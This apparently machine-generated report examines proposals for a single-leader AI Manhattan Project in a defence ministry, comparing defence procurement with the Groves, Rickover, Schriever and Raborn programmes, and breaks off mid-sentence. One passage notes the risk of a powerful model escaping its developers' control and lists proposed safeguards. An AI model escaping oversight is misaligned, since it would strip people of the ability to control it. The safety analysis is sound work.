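# A Single-Leader AI Manhattan Project Inside a Defence Ministry: Proposals, Precedents and Bureaucratic Resistance

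## What is proposed, and how a defence ministry normally buys things

A "Manhattan Project for AI" is a proposed government programme to build the world's most capable AI models. The name comes from the American wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs under one army general, Leslie Groves. In the version closest to the original, a government puts one person inside its defence ministry in charge of building the models and gives them the money, staff and power to sign contracts.

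A single-leader programme is a project in which one named person controls the goal, the money, the contracts and the staff, and answers to one superior or a very small board. Directors do not run a single-leader programme in this sense, whatever their title, if they have to ask fifteen agencies for contributions, or if they can choose a supplier but need another office to sign the contract.

The idea of an AI Manhattan Project has spread mainly in the United States, and mainly since 2024. That year *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast that officials would be asking by 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed one. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that legislators fund one. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the commission also wanted "broad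 multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch. The commission did not say who should be in charge. In September 2026 Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous and quoted the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, describing the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2".

Much of this discussion is looser than the single-leader idea. In CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay from a Washington think tank, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen give the Army a supporting role. It would build data centres and power plants, guard them against spies, and train the workforce, while companies continued to make the models. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "US National Project" for a race by the whole government to build advanced AI and gain control over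 its development worldwide. They consider such a project unacceptably dangerous.

The closest proposal to the single-leader idea covers only the US Navy. War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* proposes that the head of the Navy name one officer with authority over the structure, training and people of a naval AI programme. Its model is Hyman Rickover, who was only a captain when he took charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion work in 1947. Sweeney's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* also proposes one senior leader for AI, but that leader would spread existing tools through the service and relieve people of tedious tasks.

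### Who builds frontier AI now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can be at the frontier in spring and behind it by autumn because newer models are more capable, so a ministry that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep developing new models indefinitely.

Most of the proposals therefore name a fixed goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. But the commission's definition contains two different targets. In it, AGI systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A programme manager would want to know whether Congress was paying for AI that matches people in general or AI that beats the best specialist in every field.

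In late 2026, a handful of companies build the frontier models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China's strongest developers are also mostly private or partly private firms, though the state directs them much more heavily. No defence ministry has publicly shown a model that competes with these companies' models.

The heads of some AI companies already have enormous individual discretion over the technology. Gibbons compares Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She notes that harm from a released model comes more slowly and through other people's actions, but one individual still decides to release it. A military project would move that discretion from several rival executives to one official.

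### National projects outside the defence ministry

The US Energy Department already runs a national AI project that people compare with the Manhattan Project. President Trump created this project, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. Its main product will be a research platform for scientists that joins supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, was put in charge of the mission.

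Gil directs the mission, but he does not control it as Groves controlled his. The order, published in the Federal Register, makes the energy secretary responsible for carrying out the mission inside the department and gives "general leadership" to the president's science adviser, who also coordinates the other agencies. The resources also come from many organisations. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other support.

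On 4 October Trump announced a White House body whose name sounds closer to the proposal, the Super Intelligence Force. "Super Intelligence" has been the US government's official term for all AI since September 2026, and doesn't carry its technical meaning of AI far beyond human ability. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which puts four officials in charge: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. Their task is to coordinate, and the announcement mentions no laboratory or budget.

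A civilian project could of course be much bigger than either of these. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, want a large national AGI programme and explicitly do not want a secret military one. Their model is Apollo, the public, civilian-led programme that put people on the Moon. Martell's view carries some weight here, since he was the first head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the central AI office of the Pentagon. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

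### A ministry that buys its AI

The Pentagon's work with frontier AI consists mostly of buying commercial products. Vincent (2025) described a plan to supply commercial AI directly to users across the department, for office work as well as for fighting. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff a version of Google's Gemini. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he announced a month later that another company's models would be added.

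The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a customer depends on its suppliers. Anthropic's Claude models were the first of their kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, but the company refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of federal contracts. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally retaliated, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems and that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement.

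Some people have cited that episode to argue that a ministry should build its own models. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called for models that the US government and its closest allies can control and audit themselves. It suggested "government-led model development" as one route, alongside partnerships with research institutions and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A ministry that only changed supplier or wrote a tougher contract would still be buying its models from someone else.

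In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. Financial Express describes its work as robotic and drone warfare, so the new command does not make the Pentagon a builder of AI.

### State ownership

Full state ownership of AI companies does not by itself determine who directs their work. A government could own every AI company and leave each under its existing managers, or it could run a single-leader project while owning none of them.

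Some writers want full government ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a technology this dangerous cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. Politicians and companies have discussed much smaller stakes. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) says Altman has floated the idea that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity. Trump, asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, answered "I might". CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* compares this with the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. That stake, about 9.9% of the common stock for $8.9 billion, carries no board seat and so does not let the government direct research.

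A military project could more plausibly rest on government control of AI companies than on ownership of them. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, analyses a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It might do so using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give government orders priority and direct some industrial production. The companies would remain private, but she suggests that, read literally, the Act would let the government compel them to accept its contracts and take up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She adds that whether this is feasible is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

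The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Washington might gradually take control of the labs. The government would begin with reporting and testing, then demand a say over some training runs and releases, then draw the companies into classified development with priority access to chips and power. It would seize the labs only if these steps failed or after a crisis. A single-leader project would fit best in the classified development stage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more doubtful about state-run projects of any kind, because the US government has had little interest in or experience with large ones for decades. It expects a partnership from which the companies can profit.

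### How a ministry buys a radio

Suppose the US Army wants a new radio for its infantry squads. Buying it takes four steps. Other countries' defence ministries follow much the same order, through different offices.

1. **Somebody writes a requirement.** An Army office sets down what the radio must do: its range, its weight, its battery life, the older radios it has to work with. The Army's leaders can refuse to approve the document. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior officer, has traditionally been able to object as well, for instance if the Marines could not talk to the thing.

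2. **The radio gets a place in the budget.** This cycle starts about two years before the Army can spend any money. The Army's own budget staff can prefer trucks. The Pentagon's comptroller and cost analysts can cut the request, and so can the White House budget office. Then Congress can decline to pay.

3. **An official signs a contract.** Only a contracting officer, who holds a written warrant to commit public money, can do this, and a general without a warrant cannot. The contracting officer may refuse, usually on a lawyer's advice. A company that loses the competition can protest to the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, which normally halts the work until the office has ruled.

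4. **The ministry tests the radio and approves it for use.** Army testers can report that it fails in rain. The National Security Agency has to approve its encryption, and a security official has to let it onto the network. The official who oversees the programme then decides whether to order it in quantity.

About a dozen offices can therefore block a purchase, and no single office can approve it on behalf of the others. The defence secretary can overrule many of them, but not Congress. Reforms since 2025 have changed some of the offices and their powers, but not the order of the steps.

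### The same steps with an AI model

Buying a frontier model this way is already difficult at the requirement stage, because the commission's definition of AGI does not set a number, as a requirement for a radio's range does. A requirement that copied the best model on the market would be out of date before the budget cycle finished.

An AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would need far more money than Congress has so far considered for a national AI project. Chessen and Martell put the Manhattan Project's cost at about 0.4% of national output a year, which they translate into $100 billion today. That is about eighty times the $1.2 billion the White House requested for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for the president-backed Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected that request, FedScoop reports, and the Senate's draft bill would cap Genesis-related work at roughly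 $467.8 million across three offices.

Contracts would be awkward because there are so few possible suppliers. A company that lost a competition might protest, and the leader would still need its engineers and computers. The Anthropic case shows that such a company can take the Pentagon to court and win.

Testing is the hardest step to justify skipping. A ministry can send a faulty radio back to the factory, but Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a powerful model could do catastrophic harm before anyone fields it, because a spy might steal it during training or it might escape its developers' control. She therefore wants a government project to face more checks than a radio does, including formal checkpoints, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can trigger, and a board of experts with legal authority to forbid the training of a new model. The attraction of a single leader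 is that fewer people can block decisions, and her safeguards would restore some of those vetoes.

The Pentagon has tried before to push AI past its own procedures. According to CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, the department set up the CDAO as the equal of its research and engineering office, to turn prototypes that kept stalling into tools that people used. In August 2025, as Vincent notes, the research and engineering office took control of the CDAO. The CDAO was only meant to get AI into use, and a leader with orders to build AGI would want the Pentagon to grant far more money and freedom. It is unclear whether one person could get round the requirement writers, budget staff, contracting officers and testers, or whether the Pentagon would allow it.

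## 1942 to 1946: how one general ran the Manhattan Project

The American general Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942 until the end of 1946, and people who want a single leader for AI often have him in mind. During the Second World War he bypassed most of the offices that can block a military purchase. His powers were very wide, but he inherited three years of research, and other people ran large parts of the work.

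### Three years of committees

On 11 October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought President Franklin Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt wrote back on 19 October that he had set up a committee to study uranium, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Energy Department.

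For two years the work stayed small, and most of it was done in universities. By March 1940 physicists had shown that the uranium atoms that split most readily are uranium-235, which makes up about 1 in every 140 atoms of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so making a uranium bomb would mean separating them by their tiny difference in weight, which nobody had done in quantity.

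The pace changed in December 1941, when the United States entered the war. A Top Policy Group now set broad policy. Its members were the vice president, the war secretary, the Army chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Spending was still modest. The scientists' committee gave the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue work on one separation method, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Bush expected pilot plants to cost four or five million dollars, Smyth wrote in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account the government released in 1945. Bush wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction began.

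The Army joined the project in mid-1942 but shared control with Bush's civilian office. That office kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million, while the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of construction. In August the Corps created the Manhattan District, named for the location of its first headquarters in New York. Its first head, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious. By mid-September he had not bought the Tennessee site for the plants or obtained a priority rating high enough to get scarce materials quickly.

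### Groves's first ten days

The Army put Groves in charge of the whole project on 17 September 1942. He was the Corps's deputy chief of construction and had supervised the building of the Pentagon. He had been hoping for a combat post overseas, according to *Leslie R. Groves*, a profile from OSTI, the Energy Department's information office. Bush doubted that he had the rank or the tact for the job and wrote, "I fear we are in the soup!" (quoted in Sciencemadness' *Groves takes command*).

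On 18 September Groves sent his deputy, Kenneth Nichols, to buy about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Edgar Sengier, a Belgian mining executive who had shipped it from the Congo to New York. Sengier reportedly said he had been waiting for the visit, according to the history pages of Y-12, a Tennessee weapons plant that dates from the project. On 19 September Groves approved the purchase of 52,000 acres at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and secured the use of the country's top priority rating. Four days later the Army promoted him to brigadier general, a rank that might impress the senior scientists. Marshall stayed on under him as district engineer.

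This is probably the best evidence for the single-leader idea in the project's history. The ore was already in a warehouse on Staten Island and the site was already under consideration, but the project had lacked someone who could make a decision and enforce it. These were easy decisions, though, and Groves took much longer to settle the harder question of which way of making bomb material would work.

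### The committee above him

Groves had superiors in the Top Policy Group, but they were too busy to supervise him, so in September 1942 the war secretary, Henry Stimson, proposed a committee of seven or nine people to do it. Groves objected and asked for three, because he could keep three people well informed, as *Military Policy Committee* explains, and he got his way. Bush took the chair, with Conant as his alternate. Admiral William Purnell represented the Navy and General Wilhelm Styer the Army.

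The committee dealt with more than budgets. Arjun Makhijani writes that at its meeting on 5 May 1943 it discussed personnel, technical problems, a study of radioactive poisons, where to use the first bomb, and a cover story to leak to people living near Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico.

The following month, *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (Roosevelt, 1943) described the work as being under Groves's "immediate supervision" and the "general direction" of Bush's committee. It addressed Groves as "the one who has charge of all the development and manufacturing aspects". This arrangement meets the report's definition of a single-leader programme.

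Late in the war, after the Army had sent Styer to the Philippines, General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply command, asked Groves to get Styer's seat on the board for his own chief of staff. Groves recalled in an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum that he told Somervell he could not arrange it and would have to ask Bush and Purnell.

### Priority over other war work

In 1942 the War Production Board decided which factories made what. Every military programme had a priority rating, and manufacturers had to accept rated orders and fill them in order of rating. The ordinary ratings ran from AA-1 downwards, and AAA overrode them all.

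The Manhattan Project's priority rating was only AA-3, the same as other wartime construction. The Joint Chiefs had reserved higher ratings for needs such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane petrol. The low rating helped keep the project secret, because a higher one would have alerted thousands of clerks and suppliers to something unusual in Tennessee. According to the Army's history of the project's purchasing, Manhattan District (1947), the rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 but did not reach AA-1 until July 1944, when other construction projects moved up too.

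In September 1942 Groves gained a way to move individual items ahead of the queue. According to Y-12's account, he called on Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, wrote the letter granting the power himself, and told the reluctant Nelson that he would go to the president. A formal authorisation followed on 26 September. Groves and the district engineer could now put an AAA rating on any item that would otherwise arrive too late, a power no other programme had. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each use of AAA. Groves's people could not give one without revealing what the item was for, so a single liaison officer in Washington issued the ratings and reported each one to the board and the Army within 24 hours.

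Early in 1943, for example, the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric. AA-1 orders already made up 80% of the company's order book, so an AA-3 order would have waited behind them. The liaison office raised the order's priority to AAA, and the equipment came on time.

The project issued a little over $77 million of AAA certificates in three and a half years, about 4% of its cost. In the five months from October 1944, though, it issued 41% of all AAA certificates in the country by value, more than the rest of the Army or the Navy.

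Even so, Groves's staff spent much of their time scavenging for materials and equipment. The magnets in one of the separation plants needed more copper than the country could spare from making shells, so the Treasury lent some 14,700 tons of silver as a substitute. Early in 1944 Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools that manufacturers could not supply for four to six months. The liaison office heard that an aircraft factory on Long Island was losing its contracts and posted an officer inside to stop anyone else from removing the tools. It kept Army trucks ready, haggled with the Navy and got all seventy. OSTI's *Manhattan District History* notes that Groves himself commissioned the official history, so its approving accounts of such episodes call for some caution. Still, they show that the project did not have an unlimited claim on American industry.

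### Money that Congress could not see

At the end of 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that building a bomb would cost about $400 million. He wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". He asked instead for money the president could spend at his own discretion, and Roosevelt agreed. According to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush also wanted to avoid the committees because he feared that none would believe the bomb was anything but science fiction.

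The money came out of other budget lines. Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, names two: funds that Congress had voted for the Corps of Engineers, and "Expediting Production", a heading that Patterson supervised himself as under secretary of war. By 1944 these funds no longer covered the costs. Stimson, Bush and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, asked the leaders of the House to pass a much larger sum without explaining it to their members. Congress then approved $800 million under "Expediting Production". Catie Edmondson of the New York Times, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, found that only seven or eight legislators knew what it was for. One senator got a phone call about the secret meeting an hour beforehand and was ordered not to tell his staff where he was going. Edmondson found no sign in the floor debates that anyone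 questioned the item.

Members of Congress could still see that something very large was happening, because constituents who worked on it passed on rumours of waste and lavish housing. Harry Truman's Senate committee, which investigated waste in war contracts, decided to visit the plutonium site in Washington state, but the War Department refused. In early 1944 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending who paid for his own inspection trips, asked to see the project, but Patterson talked him out of it.

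A year later Engel was harder to put off. In February 1945 Patterson told another House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project had spent $1.2 billion, but he declined to answer several other questions. Engel was angry at being refused details, so Patterson and Groves went to see him and two colleagues. Patterson told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that its scientists and contractors were of the highest quality. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. His colleagues suggested showing him a rough list of costs for land, roads, housing and industrial buildings. Patterson recommended this because he thought it would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel and a few others finally visited Oak Ridge later that year with the approval of Truman, who was by then president and knew the secret.

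By law, the General Accounting Office settled nearly all government accounts independently of the departments (ibiblio, *General Accounting Office*). Its auditors checked whether each payment was lawful and documented, and a clerk could check a bill for steel without knowing what the building was for. Congress was responsible for judging whether the building was worth its price, but almost nobody there knew enough to raise the question.

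Bush's estimate of $400 million was about a fifth of the final cost. Wellerstein points out that modern defence projects overrun by similar amounts, so secrecy and a single leader did not improve the forecast. But they prevented any committee from stopping the work when costs exceeded the estimate.

### Contracts and land

Groves hired companies to build most of the project and operate nearly all of it. The Nuclear Museum lists DuPont, Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman, General Electric, Westinghouse, Chrysler and dozens more, and writes that Groves had "a virtual blank check". He chose the firms himself and appealed to their executives' patriotism. Because there was usually no competition, no losing bidder could hold up the work with a protest.

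Under most of the contracts, the government reimbursed a firm's costs and added a fixed fee, so the firm did not have to guess a price for a plant that nobody had designed yet. The government bore all the risk of overruns. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington state, took a fee of one dollar to avoid being called a war profiteer, as it had been after the First World War.

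The project also acquired land quickly, because in wartime the government could condemn it and settle the price afterwards. After Oak Ridge, the project took more than 400,000 acres around Hanford, and some families on these sites had only weeks to leave.

### Security

Groves also controlled access to information. According to Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he was responsible for security, intelligence about enemy work on the bomb, and planning for the bomb's use, as well as science and construction. Workers learned only what their own jobs required. CSIS notes that the project had its own counterintelligence organisation under Major John Lansdale, who watched the sites and vetted staff with help from the FBI.

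Groves therefore decided both what the project needed and what risks it could take. In July 1943 he ordered his security officers to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he had picked to run Los Alamos, regardless of what was in their files. The officers objected because Oppenheimer had had many communist friends. In an ordinary ministry that dispute could have lasted months, but Groves's order settled it and Oppenheimer remained director.

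The secrecy worked much better against Congress than against spies. The project recorded more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The official history, written in 1944, concluded that investigators had kept any substantial information from foreign agents. Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014) calls that belief mistaken. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, were passing bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

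### Why the project paid for several methods at once

The two possible materials for a bomb were uranium-235 and plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Plutonium is chemically different from uranium, so chemists can separate the two, but nobody had yet built a working reactor when Groves took over.

The report sent to Roosevelt in June 1942 listed four methods that might work. Three would separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, pushing it through porous barriers, or bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets. The fourth was the reactor. All four were still under consideration when Groves took over, and *The Manhattan Project* stresses that fully committing to all of them would have been a serious problem even for a high-priority project.

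Trying the four methods one after another would have been cheaper, but each failure might have taken a year or more. If each method had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, a single method would fail half the time, while all four would fail only one time in sixteen. Money was easier to find than time, so it made sense to pay for plants that might prove useless.

The report to Roosevelt had already recommended this approach, building the most promising plant first and giving the others whatever priority the war could spare. Groves forced decisions by the end of 1942, which meant going from laboratory results towards full-size plants with little testing in between. The project dropped centrifuges that autumn. In 1944 it added liquid thermal diffusion, a process the Navy had been developing separately.

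Pursuing several methods at once helped in an unexpected way. No single uranium plant worked well enough alone, so the project ran them in sequence, each enriching the material further for the next. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and Hanford's plutonium went into the Nagasaki bomb. In mid-1944, physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from a reactor would go off too early in the simple bomb design they had planned, so Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around a much harder one.

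### Who else ran the project

A scientist decided on that reorganisation, and Groves could not have made the decision without him. Oppenheimer directed the research at Los Alamos, though he answered to Groves. DuPont's engineers ran Hanford, and Union Carbide's ran the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. British scientists worked at every site.

The Corps of Engineers mattered as much as any of them. Groves could build fast partly because the Corps already had contracting officers, lawyers, land agents and construction crews all over the country. Nearly all the project's construction equipment came from other jobs that the Corps or its partners had finished. Robert S. Norris, Groves's biographer, thinks that the fame of a few scientists has distorted the story, and that the project was mainly a gigantic engineering and industrial effort run by the Army.

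### Cost and workforce

The project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars. Spending peaked at somewhat under $1 billion a year, the 0.4% of American output that Chessen and Martell cite.

Patterson put the workforce at 120,000 in February 1945, and it had been somewhat larger at the height of construction in mid-1944. Most were construction workers and plant operators. More than 55,000 railway carloads of materials and equipment went to Tennessee alone.

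### How far the precedent reaches

The Manhattan Project succeeded under one leader, but that doesn't show that having one leader was the reason. Other countries offer a rough comparison. Gosling writes that the German government never developed a coherent strategy for its research, which fits the case for a single leader. But he also writes that Britain, which had made important theoretical contributions, lacked the resources to continue while fighting for its survival. The United States was rich, and two oceans protected its factories. A committee with $2 billion might also have built the bomb, perhaps later.

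Gibbons and others object to any comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Anyone who accepts the comparison still has to account for four conditions that helped Groves.

1. **The goal was a physical object.** A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and the test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 settled the matter. Until then Groves could judge each plant by how much usable material it produced. An AI project that aims at AGI has no agreed test of that kind, so its leader could declare success early or never.

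2. **The country was in a total war.** Manufacturers had to fill the government's orders in the sequence it laid down, and wartime censorship restrained the press. Jones (1985), in *Manhattan*, the Army's official history, writes of "what was believed to be a desperate race with Germany". The belief was wrong, since German scientists were hardly nearer a bomb in 1945 than in 1939, but it persuaded people to go along with a great deal.

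3. **No company had a rival business to protect.** Nobody was selling atomic bombs in 1942. Groves asked firms to do something that they would never have done for themselves, and DuPont did it for a dollar. The companies that build frontier AI already sell it, and they employ the people a military project would need. CSIS argues that AI also rests on known mathematics and a wide network of firms, so secluded laboratories would help less.

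4. **The president backed it personally.** Nelson gave up the AAA rating to an officer who was ready to go to Roosevelt. When Truman took office he gave Groves his support immediately. A leader with the same title and a lukewarm president would have had to ask Nelson nicely.

The third condition is furthest from the situation in 2026. A war or a determined president could bring back the second and fourth, but neither would make the AI companies as indifferent to the product as DuPont was.

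The AAA authority depended less on the war than the rest of the arrangement did. It left the normal queue in place but let one office override it for items that would otherwise arrive late, and the office had to report every use within a day. A ministry could copy that without giving anyone Groves's other powers.

Groves's position did not last long after the war. Once the bomb was public, Congress could openly debate who should control it, and in 1946 it chose civilians. At the end of that year, the Manhattan District handed its work to the new Atomic Energy Commission, which was led by five commissioners instead of one general.

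## 1949 to 1993: later military programmes built around one leader

From 1947 the armed services had to go through the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to get a reactor, and they again faced the budget reviews and committees that Groves had avoided. Even so, during the 1950s three American officers produced major new weapons or engines faster than their services usually did. Hyman Rickover built the reactors for nuclear submarines, Bernard Schriever built the Air Force's first long-range ballistic missiles, and William Raborn built Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines. All three had less formal power than Groves, and they protected their programmes in different ways.

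| | Rickover | Schriever | Raborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered to | The chief of the Navy's Bureau of Ships and the commission's director of reactor development | The head of the Air Force's research command, with two review committees above | The Navy secretary |
| Money | Ordinary Navy and commission budgets | A separate missile budget in one yearly plan | Navy money with a high national priority |
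| Time in charge | Late 1940s to 1982 | 1954 to 1959 | 1955 to 1962 |
| Protection from other offices | Two jobs at once, and friends in Congress | Special procedures that removed most reviews | A reputation for brilliant management |

### Rickover's two jobs

Rickover was a captain in the Bureau of Ships, the office that designed and bought the Navy's vessels. In August 1948 the bureau put him in charge of a small nuclear power branch, and early in 1949 he also became head of a matching branch at the Atomic Energy Commission. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the Navy created its branch at his urging, which pushed the commission to organise its own side, and the Navy then ordered him to report to both. He then drafted the formal requirement for a nuclear submarine, which the Navy's chief signed in August 1949.

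Rickover's posts in the Navy and at the Atomic Energy Commission were both modest, but Hewlett and Duncan (1974), in *Nuclear Navy*, the commission's official history of the programme, argue that holding both gave him more freedom than either agency would have allowed him alone. It was almost impossible for either agency to act without his knowledge. He could speak for the Navy at the commission and for the commission at the Navy, which sometimes got him past the paperwork, and he could draw staff and resources from both. He could also start things when nobody else would. He might write a letter asking the Navy for a decision, get his superior at the commission to sign it, and then draft the Navy's approval for his naval superior, though each signature could still take weeks of persuasion.

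Hewlett and Duncan stress that the Navy never gave the project open-ended funds or an overriding priority, although the commission was generous. The propulsion machinery for all thirty nuclear ships in service by the end of 1962 cost a little over $500 million, about a fifth of what the Navy spent on shipbuilding and conversion in 1962 alone. The first of them, the submarine *Nautilus*, began sea trials in January 1955, less than five and a half years after the requirement was set.

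Rickover also had the advantage of staying in his post. The Navy normally moved officers every few years and retired captains it did not promote. In 1952 it passed him over for rear admiral, and he seemed headed for retirement at 53. TIME reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee then held up the promotions of 39 other captains until the Navy explained itself. The Navy secretary ordered a special board to choose one new admiral qualified in nuclear propulsion. Between 1947 and 1962 Rickover worked under seven defence secretaries, nine Navy secretaries and six chiefs of his own bureau. Newcomers who disagreed with him had to argue with a staff that had been building reactors for a decade. Some of his officers gave up their naval careers to remain with him.

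A leader like Rickover is hard to remove or hold in check. From 1964 he persuaded one president after another to postpone his retirement, two years at a time, until 1982. Three years after he left, the Navy secretary censured him for accepting $68,703 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built many of his submarines, according to TIME's *Hyman George Rickover*. Critics also claimed that his influence had held back more advanced kinds of reactor. Hewlett and Duncan thought it too early to judge this, but doubted that other designs would have led to so many working plants.

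President Reagan kept the double post for Rickover's successors but limited each to an eight-year term. His executive order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires one person to direct the programme in both the Navy and the Energy Department, which had inherited the commission's reactor work. The director must have a technical background in the field and has direct access to the secretaries of both departments, who can shorten or extend the term only if they agree. Congress re-enacted these provisions in December 2025 (Counsel Stack, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025), so the arrangement is still in force forty years after Rickover's death. A government that wanted one AI leader working across two departments could use the same legal form.

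### The Gillette procedures

The Pentagon had appointed a missile chief before Schriever. In 1950 the defence secretary, George Marshall, made K. T. Keller director of guided missiles, but the services kept running their own projects, and a later secretary, Charles Wilson, abolished the office. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) describes the period as more than a decade of fumbling with "czars, directors, committees, assistants, special assistants".

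In 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann reported that an intercontinental missile was feasible, and the Air Force sent Schriever to California to build one. He soon found that paperwork was slowing the programme. He pressed for a committee to reduce it and served on that committee under Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official. Wilson approved the committee's plan on 8 November 1955.

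The plan replaced separate reviews of the missile programme by five assistant secretaries of defence and the president's Budget Bureau with a single committee of the same officials under the deputy defence secretary. Only that committee and a second one for the Air Force, chaired by the Air Force secretary, could review the budget. Schriever's staff put plans, budget and progress reports into one document a year, and other Air Force programmes could not interfere with the missile programme's money.

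The Air Force's purchasing command also sped up contracts by placing a team in Schriever's division that could issue letter contracts of any amount. These let a company start work, and be paid for it, before the two sides had agreed the full terms. Construction had been even slower than contracting, because securing funds normally took at least eighteen months. Gillette's committee put the year's construction into the same yearly plan as a single lump sum, which the defence secretary, the Budget Bureau and Congress would review when the Air Force reported how it had spent the money.

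The procedures cut the number of review levels for ballistic missiles from 42 to 10, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force missile unit. Schriever still had far more supervision than Groves. He had a superior in the research command, and the people who signed his contracts belonged to a different command. But he could get a decision from a known set of people once a year, and his staff had orders to report directly to Air Force headquarters any agency that failed to cooperate.

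Thor, a medium-range missile from the same division, was operational in Britain by June 1959, three and a half years after it began. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares that with the eight to ten years weapons had usually taken. It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the Gillette procedures, because two months before Wilson approved them, President Eisenhower had given Atlas, Schriever's first intercontinental missile, the country's highest research priority. TIME's *A Quiet Retirement* credits that priority and generous appropriations along with Schriever's skill.

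Schriever's technical supervision caused more trouble. No single manufacturer understood all the parts of a missile, so he hired a young company, Ramo-Wooldridge, to set the specifications and direct the other contractors. Convair, which was building Atlas, had wanted that job. Other firms disliked showing their methods to a company that might soon compete with them. The Air Force barred the supervising company from making hardware, then in 1960 set up a non-profit body, the Aerospace Corporation, which had no products to sell. A ministry that asked one AI company to supervise its rivals' work would meet the same objection.

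### Polaris and its charts

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, chose Raborn to lead Polaris for his ability to get along with people. Raborn was a seagoing officer and not an engineer, so he left the engineering to a technical director and spent his time on organisation, speeches and publicity. His Special Projects Office was outside the Navy's usual bureaus. The first Polaris submarine, the *George Washington*, entered service at the end of 1959, powered by one of Rickover's reactors.

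The office became famous for a planning method called PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. Planners broke the project into tasks, drew a network showing which tasks had to wait for others, and asked engineers for three guesses at how long each would take. The expected time was

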